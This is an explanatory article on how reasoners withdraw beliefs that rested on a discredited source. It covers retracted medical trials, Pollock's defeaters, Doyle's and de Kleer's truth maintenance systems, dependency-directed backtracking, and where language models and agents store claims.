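# Withdrawing a Discredited Source: How Truth Maintenance Systems and Neural Networks Revise the Conclusions Drawn From It

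## What withdrawing a source requires

Belief revision is the study of how a reasoner, whether a person or a computer program, should change its beliefs when new information arrives. One standing problem is what a reasoner should do when it has accepted claims from a document, person, dataset or instrument, drawn conclusions from them, and later learned that the source was unreliable. It should give up whatever rested on that source alone and keep whatever has other support. It should not conclude that the source's claims are false, since an unreliable source can be right by accident.

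Since the 1970s, computer scientists have built programs called truth maintenance systems, which handle the problem by recording what they derived each belief from. Developers produce the large language models behind today's chatbots by adjusting billions of numbers in response to text, and those numbers include no record of which document a given belief came from. Experiments are needed to determine whether such a model still changes the right conclusions when a source is discredited.

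A small medical example illustrates most of the difficulty. Suppose a journal retracts a trial report, R, that supported the claims that a drug lowers blood pressure (a) and that it is safe at 10 mg (b). A patient registry, Q, compiled independently of the trial, also supports b. Together, a and b are the premises for a derived conclusion, that doctors should prescribe the drug (c).

| Claim | Support before the retraction | After the retraction |
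|---|---|---|
| a: the drug lowers blood pressure | R | goes |
| b: the drug is safe at 10 mg | R, and separately Q | stays, because of Q |
| c: doctors should prescribe the drug | a and b together | goes, because a has gone |
| The drug does not lower blood pressure | none | still has no support |

The last row is the easiest to get wrong. The evidence that the drug works has disappeared, but nobody has shown that the drug fails. Here, withdrawing a source means removing its support for a claim without asserting that the claim is false. The same goes for c. A doctor who no longer has grounds to prescribe the drug and a doctor who believes it useless will both stop prescribing it, but they will respond differently if a good new trial shows that it works. The first can accept the result, while the second has to weigh it against a contrary belief that never had any evidence behind it.

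A correct withdrawal therefore has to meet five requirements:

1. Find every claim that depends on the source, directly or through other claims.
2. Drop the claims that no longer have any support.
3. Keep the claims that something else still supports.
4. Do not assert the negation of a claim merely because its support has gone.
5. Restore everything if the source turns out to be sound after all.

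Medical research gives an idea of how much work withdrawing a source takes when nobody has kept convenient records of what depends on it. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, looked for what depended on 1,330 retracted randomised trials. The trials had 82,398 citations. The citing papers included 847 systematic reviews (which gather the existing studies on a question) that had pooled numbers from the retracted trials with numbers from others. Sixty trained student volunteers extracted the data. The team could reproduce 3,902 of the individual poolings, called meta-analyses, and reran each one without the retracted trials, leaving everything else unchanged. This is withdrawal in the strict sense, because nothing replaces the removed trials.

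The direction of the pooled effect changed in 8.4% of the meta-analyses, and its statistical significance changed in 16.0%. Most of the meta-analyses, like claim b, kept at least their direction because of the remaining trials. Those with fewer trials were more fragile, with the odds of a change in direction 2.63 times as high for a meta-analysis of 10 studies as for one of 20 or more. Some meta-analyses lost every trial, and Xu and colleagues treated their results as having moved from evidence to no evidence, which is the right way to treat claim a.

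Unlike in the drug example, real support comes in degrees, which complicates the fourth requirement. If removing a bad trial changes the sign of a pooled estimate, a reviewer may have some reason to believe the opposite of the old conclusion. But that reason comes from the remaining trials. The requirement rules out only inferring from a trial's unreliability that its result is false.

Researchers often fail at the first two requirements. Sixty-eight of the reviews whose conclusions were distorted by the retracted trials were used in 157 guideline documents, which are the real-life counterpart of claim c. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that only 5% of systematic reviews were corrected after a retraction. A language model that goes on recommending the drug would be making the same mistake as these researchers, and it may well have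 learned the recommendation from guidelines that nobody corrected.

The third requirement is easy to misapply. Claim b survives only because the registry is independent of the trial. If the registry had copied its safety figures from R, both those figures and b would have to be withdrawn along with R. The number of documents that repeat a claim is thus a poor measure of its support, since a hundred news stories about one trial add no evidence beyond the trial itself.

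A reasoner must also be careful about which claims it restores. If an inquiry clears R, claims a and c should return, and b should regain its second support. If R stays retracted but a new trial finds that the drug lowers blood pressure, a should return, and so should c, because b never left. But anything else that only R reported, such as that the drug takes effect within a week, should stay out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) gives a similar example. Someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, learns that the book is a novel, and stops believing that she had any child. A reliable source then reports that she did have a child. The reader should accept this, but should not restore the earlier beliefs that she had a son and that she had a daughter. What a reasoner may restore depends on which source has regained its standing,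 so a reasoner that remembers only which beliefs it gave up cannot restore them correctly.

### Undercutting and rebutting evidence

Philosophers have two terms for the distinction behind the fourth requirement. John Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* studies inferences that make a conclusion reasonable without guaranteeing it, so that later information can force the reasoner to take the conclusion back. Pollock called such information a defeater. Someone who has seen many white swans and no others may conclude that all swans are white. A black swan is a rebutting defeater because it is a reason to think the conclusion false.

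An undercutting defeater instead attacks the step from the evidence to the conclusion. In Pollock's example, an ornithologist named Herbert reports that not all swans are white. Simon, whom the listener regards as very reliable, then says that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's remark is a reason to stop relying on Herbert's report, but not a reason to think the report is false, because Herbert might have got it right by luck. The retraction of R likewise undercuts the step from "R reports that the drug lowers blood pressure" to "the drug lowers blood pressure".

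An undercutting defeater attacks one inference, whereas a rebutting defeater attacks a conclusion and so counts against every argument for it. The retraction undercuts the argument from R for claim b, about the drug's safety, but leaves the argument from Q intact. A new study in which patients on 10 mg suffered liver damage would rebut b, and a doctor would have to weigh it against the registry as well. A reasoner that mistakes a retraction for a rebuttal may therefore assert that the drug does not lower blood pressure, and may also reject a safety claim that still has good support. For Pollock, a conclusion stands as long as at least one undefeated argument supports it, which is equivalent to the third requirement.

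In his swan example, Herbert's testimony had overridden the earlier observations of white swans. Once Simon discredits Herbert, the listener may again conclude from those observations that all swans are white. So withdrawing a source can restore beliefs as well as remove them. This also covers the fifth requirement, because an inquiry that clears R in effect discredits the retraction notice and so restores whatever the notice had defeated.

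Many actual retractions fit the undercutting pattern well. According to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, recommends retraction when nobody can verify a paper's authorship and when a paper involves misrepresentation, such as undisclosed use of AI. Neither ground bears directly on whether the findings are true. Other retractions may both undercut and rebut a claim. For example, if a notice explains that the authors swapped the treatment and placebo groups, the error undercuts the original claim and the corrected data may rebut it. A reasoner might also treat fabrication as evidence against a claim, on the grounds that people fabricate results mainly when the honest ones disappoint. That could be a fair inference, but it needs its own premise about why people fabricate,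 and the reasoner should not draw it from the word "retracted" alone.

After the withdrawal, confidence that the drug lowers blood pressure should return to the level that the remaining evidence warrants. If nobody else has tested the drug, that level may be quite low, so "it probably doesn't work" can be a good answer after the retraction if it would have been a good answer before the trial. It is a mistake to let the retraction itself push confidence below that level.

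Logicians make a related distinction between contraction and revision. Contraction removes a claim. *Declarative Representation of Revision Strategies* defines it as making the claim underivable without assuming its negation. Revision adds a new claim and, as Almeida and Casals (2026) describe it in their survey *From Doyle to AGM*, first contracts the beliefs that would contradict that claim. Withdrawing a source requires only contraction, since it adds no new claim.

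Most methods for changing a fact inside a language model are therefore an imperfect test of withdrawal. They make replacement edits, which exchange a stored fact for a different stated value. Such an edit would make the model answer that the drug raises blood pressure or has no effect on it, much as strong rebutting evidence would. Replacement suits cases where the fact itself has changed, as when a company appoints a new chief executive, but a retraction supplies no new value. A model could pass every test of replacement and still be unable to return to having no view.

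Even contraction does not quite match withdrawal, because contraction targets a claim and withdrawal targets a source. Contracting claim b would remove it whatever the registry contained, whereas withdrawing R should leave b in place.

### Where a language model can hold a claim

In a language model, "removing the support" means different things depending on where the claim is stored. *AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey of memory in AI systems, distinguishes between the model's weights, its context, and an external memory.

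A neural network consists of many simple processing units with connections between them, and its weights are the numbers that set the strength of each connection. Training sets the values of the weights. The model processes examples, and when its output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve it. A language model trains mostly on passages of text, and its basic task is to predict what comes next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that finetuning is further training of an already trained model on a specific dataset, such as a collection of radiological images.

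If R was in the training text, claim a may persist in the weights as a tendency to complete sentences about the drug in a certain way. *AI Meets Brain* describes such knowledge as probability distributions rather than precise factual records. The weights contain no entry for a that an engineer could look up and delete, and no label naming the trial it came from. Claim c may also be in the weights independently of a, because the training text may have included guidelines that recommend the drug outright.

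The context is the text the model receives when it answers: the user's question, the conversation so far, and any pasted documents. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, compares it to working memory in people, limited in size but open to view. R is easy to remove from the context by leaving it out of the next request. But the context also includes the model's earlier answers, so if the model has already written that doctors should prescribe the drug, that sentence remains after the trial report is removed. More often, the user leaves the report in and adds a message that the journal has retracted it, and the model has to work out the consequences itself.

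An external memory is a store of records outside the model. Software searches the store and copies relevant records into the model's context. Agents, which are language-model systems that carry out tasks over many steps, also write to such stores so that they can use their findings later. People can read and delete these records. *Learning to Remember* (2026), another survey, calls external stores explicit, inspectable and updatable, and finds memory inside the model harder to inspect and edit. An external store can also track where a record came from, but only if its designers arrange for it. Suppose an agent saves the trial report and, a week later, its own note that reads "recommend the drug". Deleting the report leaves the note in place unless something links the two.

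The same claim can be in all three places at once, and removing it from one leaves it in the others. It can also spread from one place to another. Du describes agent memory as a loop in which an agent's decisions determine what it records, and those records shape its later decisions, so one bad record can contaminate the store for many steps. If the weights still encode the claim that the drug lowers blood pressure, an agent can write the claim back into its memory after someone has removed every trace of R there.

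## Recording the reasons for each belief

An agent that deletes the trial report but mistakenly keeps its own note "recommend the drug" does so because nothing in its store connects the two. A truth maintenance system records such connections. Jon Doyle developed the first general-purpose one as a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) describes its basic operation as attaching a justification to a fact. When a new justification changes what the program believes, the system reassesses every belief that depended on the change.

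Doyle (1978), in *A Glimpse of Truth Maintenance*, observed that earlier programs also made deductions, but that the pieces of those deductions were scattered through the program's text and execution. Doyle proposed a separate component to collect them. McAllester (1990), in the survey *Truth Maintenance*, judged this separation to be Doyle's seminal idea, more than any particular mechanism.

### Nodes and justifications

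*Building Problem Solvers* (Forbus and de Kleer, 1993) divides a reasoning program into two parts. The problem solver holds facts and rules about a subject and draws conclusions from them. The truth maintenance system has a node for each claim and records which nodes follow from which others. In one of the book's examples, the problem solver has a rule that graduate students are underpaid and overworked, and the fact that Robbie is a graduate student. It concludes that Robbie is underpaid and overworked, and reports to the truth maintenance system that the node for this conclusion follows from the nodes for the rule and the fact. The truth maintenance system could not have drawn the conclusion, because it has no access to what the nodes stand for.

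Such a report is a justification. Beck (2017), in *Reviewing Justification-based Truth Maintenance Systems from a Logic Programming Perspective*, restates Doyle's system in modern terms and writes a justification as

⟨I | O → n⟩

Here n is the conclusion, I (the IN-list) is the set of nodes that must be IN, and O (the OUT-list) is the set of nodes that must be OUT. The justification is valid when both conditions hold. Robbie's justification has two nodes in its IN-list and none in its OUT-list. Justifications with an empty OUT-list are called monotonic, because adding more of them can only add beliefs.

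If both lists are empty, the justification is always valid and its conclusion is permanently IN. Truth maintenance researchers call such a node a premise, but the word usually has a broader meaning, so "fixed premise" is clearer. In Forbus and de Kleer's system, an assumption is a node that the problem solver has marked IN and can switch off later.

Forbus and de Kleer's system offers no way to remove a justification or a fixed premise. A problem solver that may need to withdraw trial report R later must therefore enter "trial report R is sound" as an assumption from the start, rather than as a fixed premise.

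### Withdrawing the trial report

In the drug example, the problem solver makes "R is sound" and "Q is sound" assumptions and records four justifications:

- J1: a (the drug lowers blood pressure), from "R is sound"
- J2: b (it is safe at 10 mg), from "R is sound"
- J3: b, from "Q is sound"
- J4: c (doctors should prescribe it), from a and b

It also creates a node for "the drug does not lower blood pressure", which has no justification at all.

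For every IN node, the system marks one valid justification as the current support. One is enough, and listing every possible line of support could take exponentially long. Suppose that J2 arrived before J3, so that b's current support is J2. When the journal retracts R, the problem solver switches off the assumption "R is sound", and Forbus and de Kleer's algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. Label the withdrawn node OUT.
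2. Find the justifications that use this node. Wherever one of them is the current support for its conclusion, label that conclusion OUT and repeat the step for it, until there are no more to label.
3. Only then return to the nodes that have just gone OUT, and check whether any of their justifications is valid under the new labels.
4. If one is, label the node IN, mark that justification as its current support, and check whether the change makes any further justification valid.

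| Node | Before | After step 2 | At the end | Support at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R is sound | IN | OUT | OUT | none |
| Q is sound | IN | IN | IN | assumption |
| a: lowers blood pressure | IN (J1) | OUT | OUT | none |
| b: safe at 10 mg | IN (J2) | OUT | IN | J3 |
| c: doctors should prescribe | IN (J4) | OUT | OUT | none |
| Does not lower blood pressure | OUT | OUT | OUT | none |

Claim b goes OUT in step 2, even though the registry supports it, and comes back in step 4 through J3. The system then rechecks J4, which also depends on a, so c stays OUT. If J3 had been b's current support from the start, step 2 would have left b IN.

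Restoring R takes less work. The problem solver switches the assumption back on, J1 makes a IN, and J4 then makes c IN. All four justifications are still stored, so the system does not need a list of the beliefs it withdrew. If R stays retracted and a new trial supports a, the problem solver records one new justification for a, and J4 makes c IN again without the problem solver having to rederive it.

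*Justifications in Constraint Handling Rules for Logical Retraction in Dynamic Algorithms* (2017) sets a useful standard that the result after a retraction should be the same as if the retracted item had never been there. Its example is a program that finds the smallest of a set of numbers. Such a program normally discards every number larger than the smallest so far. If someone then withdraws the smallest, the program can find the next smallest only if it has kept a record of the numbers it discarded.

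Removing a particular claim is more awkward than withdrawing a source. A node stays IN as long as it has a valid justification, so removing b requires giving up everything that supports it, here both R and the registry. Forbus and de Kleer describe this as a rigid form of rationality and count it as a drawback for programs that delete facts at will. It is an advantage when a source is retracted, because the retraction gives no reason to give up the registry, which still supports b.

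### Beliefs that support each other

Forbus and de Kleer warn against looking for alternative support as soon as a node loses its current support. Doing so would avoid labelling b OUT only to bring it back, but it can leave beliefs supported only by each other.

Suppose the problem solver has also derived v, that the drug relaxes blood vessels, from a, on the grounds that relaxing blood vessels is how drugs of this type usually lower blood pressure. It has separately recorded that a follows from v, since relaxed vessels bring the pressure down. Each inference is reasonable, and while R stands they do no harm. Now the journal retracts R:

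| Node | Justifications | Before | With the shortcut | With the full algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: lowers blood pressure | from R; from v | IN | IN | OUT |
| v: relaxes blood vessels | from a | IN | IN | OUT |

With the shortcut, when a loses its support from R, the system finds that v is IN and keeps a IN because of v. It doesn't recheck v, whose own support is a, so both claims stay IN even though they came from a retracted trial. The full algorithm labels both claims OUT before it looks for other support. It then finds v OUT when it checks a, and a OUT when it checks v, so both stay OUT.

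The shortcut violates the condition of well-founded support. A node has well-founded support if there is a list of justifications, ending with one for that node, in which each justification uses only assumptions or nodes that earlier justifications in the list have established. After the retraction, no such list exists for a or v, because each would need the other to be established first. Informally, no node may be believed solely because of a circular chain of justifications (Ben-Eliyahu, 1996).

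*Belief Revision and Truth Maintenance Systems* (Shapiro, 1998) describes deletion as following the arrows forward from the deleted assumption and leaving alone any node that has another justification. Taken literally, this procedure would make the same mistake, stopping at a, which has another justification from v, and leaving the circle IN. Shapiro does mention that cycles in the justifications caused trouble and helped to motivate later designs.

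Merely counting the valid justifications for each node would be no better. Node a would start with two and drop to one when R was withdrawn, and the system would treat the remaining one as enough.

Database researchers use the same two phases. Databases with rules written in the language Datalog often compute all the consequences of their facts in advance, and must update them when someone deletes a fact. *Optimised Maintenance of Datalog Materialisations* (2017) describes Delete/Rederive, a 1993 method that deletes everything that may depend on the deleted fact and then restores whatever has another derivation. The paper finds counting alone inadequate as a general solution but useful combined with other methods. *Incremental Maintenance of DatalogMTL Materialisations* (2025) extends Delete/Rederive to rules about time.

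### Why OUT does not mean false

A node is OUT when the system has no well-founded support for it. The problem solver may have evidence against the claim, or no evidence either way, and the label is the same in both cases. With monotonic justifications alone, the system can never derive that a claim is false, so the problem solver has to create a separate node for the denial, with its own justifications. Forbus and de Kleer point out that the two nodes together give four possible states:

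| "Lowers blood pressure" | "Does not lower blood pressure" | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| IN | OUT | the drug works |
| OUT | IN | the drug does not work |
| OUT | OUT | not known |
| IN | IN | the evidence conflicts |

Retracting R moves the drug from the first row to the third. Only new evidence, such as a sound trial that found no effect, could move it to the second. As long as every OUT-list is empty, losing a justification for one node cannot justify another, so the algorithm meets the requirement not to assert a negation.

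Some of the vocabulary obscures this. Mason (1992), in *A Beginner's Guide to Belief Revision and Truth Maintenance Systems*, labels nodes "believed" and "disbelieved". "Disbelieved" means only that the fact has no valid justification, whereas in ordinary English someone who disbelieves a claim thinks it false. "Truth maintenance" is misleading too, and Mason notes that Doyle later changed the name to "reason maintenance".

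In the fourth state, both nodes are IN, and the system does not treat this as a contradiction unless the problem solver declares it one. The system can then trace the contradiction back to the assumptions behind it, a technique called dependency-directed backtracking.

### Believing something unless there is a reason not to

So far, the problem solver has had to switch off R itself. OUT-lists, which Doyle's system included from the beginning, make this automatic. The justification for a can have "R reports that the drug lowers blood pressure" in its IN-list and "R is discredited" in its OUT-list, so the system accepts a by default. When the problem solver records a reason to discredit R, this justification stops being valid and a goes OUT, while b keeps its support from the registry. In Doyle's system, an assumption is a node that is IN because something else is OUT.

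An OUT-list thus directly represents one of Pollock's undercutting defeaters. It can also represent the discrediting of a defeater. If "R is discredited" follows from the retraction notice unless the notice was issued in error, an inquiry that finds such an error makes "R is discredited" OUT, and a returns. Entering "R is discredited" as a fixed premise would be a mistake. Beck considers a similar way of switching off justifications in Doyle's system, which had no explicit way to remove them, and notes that switching one back on requires a fresh copy of it. A program that often switched justifications off and on would accumulate copies. Beck therefore adds a procedure that removes a justification outright and relabels whatever depended on it.

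OUT-lists add flexibility, but they also mean that a given set of assumptions may have several correct labellings, or none. If all the justifications are monotonic, there is always exactly one, whatever order the justifications arrived in.

Suppose two laboratories each publish a report accusing the other of fraud, and the system trusts each report unless it is discredited. If the first report is IN, the second is discredited and goes OUT, so its accusation no longer counts against the first. The second report could equally be IN and the first OUT. Both labellings satisfy every justification, and the system has no basis for choosing between them.

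This situation is easy to create by accident. Mason's main example is a bird called Opus, pushed into the Grand Canyon. Birds normally fly, so the program concludes that Opus flies and therefore lives. It is then told that Opus is a penguin. In Mason's account, "Opus flies" and "Opus lives" go OUT and "Opus does not fly" comes IN. But the justifications as written make "Opus flies" depend on the absence of "Opus does not fly", and vice versa, so a labelling in which Opus still flies and lives also satisfies them. Justifying "Opus does not fly" by his being a penguin, with nothing in the OUT-list, leaves only the labelling that Mason intended.

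Some sets of reasons have no correct labelling. Suppose the system trusts a report unless it is discredited, and the report's appendix admits that its data are fabricated. If the report is IN, the admission discredits it, so it should be OUT. If it is OUT, nothing discredits it, so it should be IN. A human reader would probably still believe the admission after rejecting the rest of the report. To get the same result, the problem solver has to record the admission as a reason that does not depend on trusting the report.

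Beck shows that Doyle's algorithm relabels two nodes forever when they are related in this way. It wrongly labels a single node IN when that node is justified by its own absence. Even when a correct labelling exists, the algorithm can run forever if it picks nodes in certain orders, although shuffling the order avoids this in practice.

Forbus and de Kleer call systems with OUT-lists surprisingly hard to use and omit them from the programs in their book. McAllester reports that most practical applications are monotonic. *Toward a Compositional Knowledge Architecture for a Shared Organizational Cortex* (Miracle, Georgiou and colleagues, 2026) adapts Doyle's approach to an organization's documents but excludes justifications that rest on the absence of a claim.

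### What relabelling costs

In the monotonic case, relabelling takes little computation. Step 2 changes labels only from IN to OUT, and step 4 only from OUT to IN, so no node changes more than twice. For each change, the algorithm checks the justifications that mention the node. If the system stores a count of how many of each justification's premises are still OUT, as Forbus and de Kleer suggest in an exercise, each check takes a small fixed amount of work. The total work then grows at most in proportion to the combined length of the justifications. McAllester gives the same linear bound for computing labels from scratch. A retraction usually takes much less work than that, because the algorithm visits only the part of the network that depends on the withdrawn source.

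Beck cites a proof by Charles Elkan that when justifications can include OUT-lists, deciding whether a set of them has any correct labelling is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm is fast in every case. Deciding whether a correct labelling still exists after adding a single justification is just as hard, even with a correct labelling of the original set to start from.

The system needs extra storage in either case, because it keeps justifications that are no longer valid so that it can reuse them if their premises return. Forbus and de Kleer warn that these can fill the problem solver's database with irrelevant material. They also advise against using a truth maintenance system where repeating an inference takes less computation than looking it up. The system is useful when inferences take a lot of computation, such as when a conclusion comes from a long engineering simulation.

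Datalog databases typically store rules and conclusions but not justifications, so they have to run the rules backwards to find out whether a deleted conclusion has other support. *Optimised Maintenance of Datalog Materialisations* reports experiments in which this step sometimes made updating impractical even after a very small change. In the drug example, J3 is already attached to b, so finding it takes a single lookup.

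### What the problem solver has to get right

The labels are reliable only if the justifications record everything each conclusion depends on. Suppose the problem solver used both a and b to conclude c, that doctors should prescribe the drug, but recorded only b. After the retraction, b is still IN, so c stays IN, and the system continues to support prescribing a drug that nobody has shown to work. The algorithm worked correctly, but it had no record that c depended on a.

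A similar failure occurs when the system treats a dependent source as independent. If the registry copied its safety figures from R and the problem solver has no record of this, J3 will not list R, and the system will wrongly keep b after R is retracted.

The system also does not check whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Shapiro notes that when the reasoner and the truth maintenance system are separate, no logical principle connects a claim to its justifications. If the problem solver supplies "the tablets are blue" as the justification for "the drug lowers blood pressure", the system will store it and keep the claim IN as long as the premise is IN.

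Finally, the labels cannot express degrees of support. A meta-analysis that pools twenty trials has all twenty in its IN-list, so retracting one makes the pooled result OUT, even if the other nineteen would give almost the same answer. The label is correct because the old figure depended on the retracted trial, but the problem solver then has to rerun the calculation without that trial, as Xu and colleagues did, and record the new result with its own justification.

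## Finding the assumption to blame for a contradiction

When a journal retracts trial report R, the reasoner knows which source to withdraw. Often, though, the reasoner knows only that two conclusions contradict each other, and must first work out which of its sources or assumptions could be responsible. Recorded justifications help with this too. According to Forbus and de Kleer, wasted effort in this kind of search led researchers to invent truth maintenance systems.

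The technique comes from electrical engineering. Working out the voltages in a circuit often requires guesses, such as that a particular transistor is switched on. If the guesses imply two different voltages at the same point, at least one guess is wrong. Stallman and Sussman (1976), in *Forward Reasoning and Dependency-Directed Backtracking in a System for Computer-Aided Circuit Analysis*, describe a program that attached a justification to every fact it deduced, naming the earlier facts and the rule it used. Users could read the justifications to see how the program reached a result, and the program used them after a failure to narrow down what to try next. Sussman (1977), in *Electrical Design*, argues that engineers need these justifications because they work by fixing designs that are almost right, and to locate a fault they have to know exactly which assumptions each result depends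 on.

### Two ways of backtracking

In a small example from Forbus and de Kleer, a designer has to choose a strategy (A or B), a material (C or D) and a method of sizing the parts (E or F), which gives eight combinations. A is incompatible with C, and B with E, but the program discovers this only by trying those pairs.

Chronological backtracking changes the most recent choice after every failure. Dependency-directed backtracking traces the justifications from the contradiction back to the choices that produced it and changes one of them.

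| Combination | Chronological | Dependency-directed |
|---|---|---|
| A, C, E | fails | fails; records {A, C} |
| A, C, F | fails | skipped |
| A, D, E | works | works |
| A, D, F | works | works |
| B, C, E | fails | fails; records {B, E} |
| B, C, F | works | works |
| B, D, E | fails | skipped |
| B, D, F | works | works |

Both methods find the same four solutions, but the chronological one tries all eight combinations and makes each mistake twice. After A, C and E fail together, it replaces E with F, although E did not contribute to the failure. The dependency-directed method traces the contradiction to A and C, so it replaces C immediately.

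The program also records {A, C} as a nogood, a set of assumptions that together lead to a contradiction. Before trying a new combination, it checks whether the combination contains a recorded nogood. This is how it avoids trying B, D and E. It discovered the conflict between B and E while C was the chosen material, but the justifications did not mention C, so the nogood {B, E} also rules out using B and E with D. If the program had recorded all of {B, C, E}, it would have ruled out only the combination it had just tried.

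Justifications also save successful work. Suppose D and F together require a long stress calculation. A program that backtracks chronologically discards the result when it goes back to replace A with B, and later repeats the calculation. A program with justifications records that the result depends only on D and F, so it can reuse the result.

In *An Assumption-based TMS*, de Kleer (1986) describes a puzzle that also has eight combinations, each requiring three slow calculations. Starting afresh for every combination takes 24 calculations. Chronological backtracking takes 14, of which only six are necessary.

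Fewer attempts do not always mean a faster program. Forbus and de Kleer tested chronological and dependency-directed backtracking on the problem of placing eight queens on a chessboard so that none can capture another. The chronological program tried 15,720 placements in 95 seconds, while the dependency-directed one tried only 2,554 but took 153 seconds. The puzzle suits chronological backtracking because checking a placement takes very little work and the latest queen is always involved in any conflict. Forbus and de Kleer expect dependency-directed backtracking to be faster on most real problems, where checking takes longer. With either method, the number of attempts grows exponentially with the number of queens.

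Developers working on Stallman and Sussman's program also learned to record every derivation of a fact. Doyle (1976) reports in *The Use of Dependency Relationships in the Control of Reasoning* that when the program kept only one derivation per fact, backtracking could leave facts supporting each other in a circle.

### Labelling beliefs with sets of assumptions

Doyle's later system holds one consistent set of beliefs at a time. When it finds a contradiction, it chooses one of the responsible assumptions and withdraws it. De Kleer found this awkward for tasks such as fault diagnosis, where a program has to compare rival explanations, because the system must relabel its beliefs every time it switches between them.

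De Kleer's alternative replaces the labels IN and OUT with a list of the circumstances in which a claim holds. An environment is a set of assumptions, and a claim holds in an environment if it follows from those assumptions and the recorded justifications. A claim's label is a list of environments with four properties:

- Soundness: the claim holds in every environment on the list.
- Consistency: no environment on the list leads to a contradiction.
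- Completeness: every consistent environment in which the claim holds contains one of those on the list.
- Minimality: no environment on the list contains another.

Keeping only the minimal sets shortens the list without losing information. If a claim follows from R alone, it also follows from R and Q together, so listing {R, Q} would add nothing.

The system computes a claim's label from its justifications. For each justification, it merges one environment from each premise's label, repeating this for every possible combination. It then pools the results from all the justifications and deletes any environment that contains a nogood or another environment in the pool.

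In the drug example, the assumptions are that the trial report is sound (R) and that the registry is sound (Q). Claim a, that the drug lowers blood pressure, follows from R, so its label is {R}. Claim b, that the drug is safe at 10 mg, follows from R and separately from Q, so its label has two environments, {R} and {Q}. Claim c, that doctors should prescribe the drug, follows from a and b together, which gives two ways to merge their environments:

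- {R} from a with {R} from b gives {R}
- {R} from a with {Q} from b gives {R, Q}

The system drops {R, Q} because it contains {R}, so c's label is just {R}. "The drug does not lower blood pressure" has no justification, so its label is empty. As with OUT, an empty label does not mean that the claim is false.

To withdraw R, the reasoner ignores every environment that contains it. It drops claims a and c, which have no other environments, and keeps claim b, which still has {Q}. The labels don't have to change, and the reasoner can restore R by no longer ignoring those environments. Before retracting R, it can also use the labels to find which claims would be lost, by looking for those whose environments all contain R.

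Circular reasoning needs no special treatment either. The relabelling algorithm needed two phases to avoid leaving claims a (the drug lowers blood pressure) and v (it relaxes blood vessels) supporting each other. Here, a passes its environment {R} to v, and v passes it back. The process then stops because a already has {R}. Since {R} is the only environment for either claim, both are withdrawn when R is.

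A copied source is also easy to represent, as long as someone records the copying. If the registry took its safety figures from the trial, the registry's argument for b depends on both R and Q. It contributes {R, Q} instead of {Q}, and the system drops {R, Q} because b already has the smaller set {R}. The label of b is then only {R}, so the registry no longer supports b after the retraction.

### A second trial that disagrees

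Suppose a second trial, S, reports that the drug does not lower blood pressure. The problem solver adds the assumption that S is sound, records that not-a follows from it, and marks a and not-a as contradictory. Merging {R} with {S} gives the nogood {R, S}.

| Claim | Label | Trusting R and Q | Trusting S and Q | Trusting only Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: lowers blood pressure | {R} | holds | – | – |
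| b: safe at 10 mg | {R}, {Q} | holds | holds | holds |
| c: doctors should prescribe | {R} | holds | – | – |
| Does not lower blood pressure | {S} | – | holds | – |

The nogood removes only environments that contain both trials, so these four labels do not change. It would affect a conclusion drawn from both. If S had also found that the body absorbs the drug within minutes, the problem solver might have combined this finding with claim a to conclude that the drug lowers blood pressure soon after a dose. That conclusion's only environment would be {R, S}, so the nogood would empty its label. Claim b holds whichever trial is right, so a doctor can rely on it while the dispute continues.

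The nogood rules out trusting both trials but does not indicate which one to distrust, so Doyle's system would have to choose. As de Kleer describes the procedure, the system picks a culprit and adds a justification against it that rests on the other assumptions involved. If it picked R, it would record that R is discredited because S is sound, but it could just as well record that S is discredited because R is sound. Either choice would remove the contradiction, but the only evidence for either is the disagreement itself.

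If the journal then retracts R for independent reasons, the reasoner should conclude from S that the drug does not lower blood pressure. If the journal retracts S too, the reasoner returns to having no view.

The contradiction may also come from an assumption that nobody has listed. Deriving a from R assumes that one sound trial settles whether the drug works, but two sound trials can disagree by chance. De Kleer makes a justification retractable by adding an extra assumption to its premises. If this assumption is added to both justifications as T, claim a has the label {R, T}, its denial has {S, T}, and the nogood becomes {R, S, T}. The reasoner can now keep both trials and give up T, which leaves it unknown whether the drug works. While T was only implicit, the system could blame only R or S, because a nogood can contain only what somebody has entered as an assumption.

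Further evidence can narrow the choice. De Kleer had earlier written a program for troubleshooting electronic circuits, which assumed that each component worked and predicted the circuit's behaviour. When the predictions conflicted, at least one of the components they depended on had to be faulty, and the best next measurement was the one likely to reveal most about which assumptions were still valid. A third trial of the drug, W, could help in the same way. If W finds that the drug works, there are two nogoods, {R, S} and {W, S}, and the reasoner has to drop at least one member of each. It can drop S alone, or both R and W. The fact that dropping S is enough is a reason to suspect it if R and W are independent, but not if W reused R's data. Choosing between such options requires some ranking of the sources, which the problem solver has to supply.

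### What the labels cost

With n assumptions there are 2ⁿ possible environments. The three assumptions R, Q and S give eight, and 1,000 assumptions give a number with 302 digits. De Kleer nevertheless considered the system practical at that size. It never lists all the environments, and a small nogood eliminates many of them at once. De Kleer argued that problems that force the system to consider every environment are hard to construct, unless they have exponentially many solutions or take exponentially long to state.

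But labels can become unmanageable long before that, even in fairly ordinary cases. Suppose a conclusion needs 20 premises, each supported by two independent sources. There are only 40 assumptions and 41 justifications, but the conclusion's label must list every way of choosing one source per premise. That makes 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, environments, none of which contains another. The relabelling algorithm would process the same 41 justifications quickly. By contrast, a result pooled from 20 trials needs all of them, so its label has just one environment with 20 members. Labels grow because of alternative support, which is also what lets a conclusion survive a retraction.

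Forbus and de Kleer therefore recommend making as few assumptions as possible. They also note that a system with IN and OUT labels relabels its conclusions whenever an assumption changes, while de Kleer's design does its work in advance. Relabelling is probably the better choice for a large collection of documents with an occasional retraction. De Kleer's design is more useful when a program must compare many combinations of sources, as in diagnosis.

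Recorded nogoods also take up space. In *Dynamic Backtracking*, Ginsberg (1993) developed a variant of dependency-directed backtracking whose memory use grows only polynomially with problem size. It still always finds a solution if one exists.

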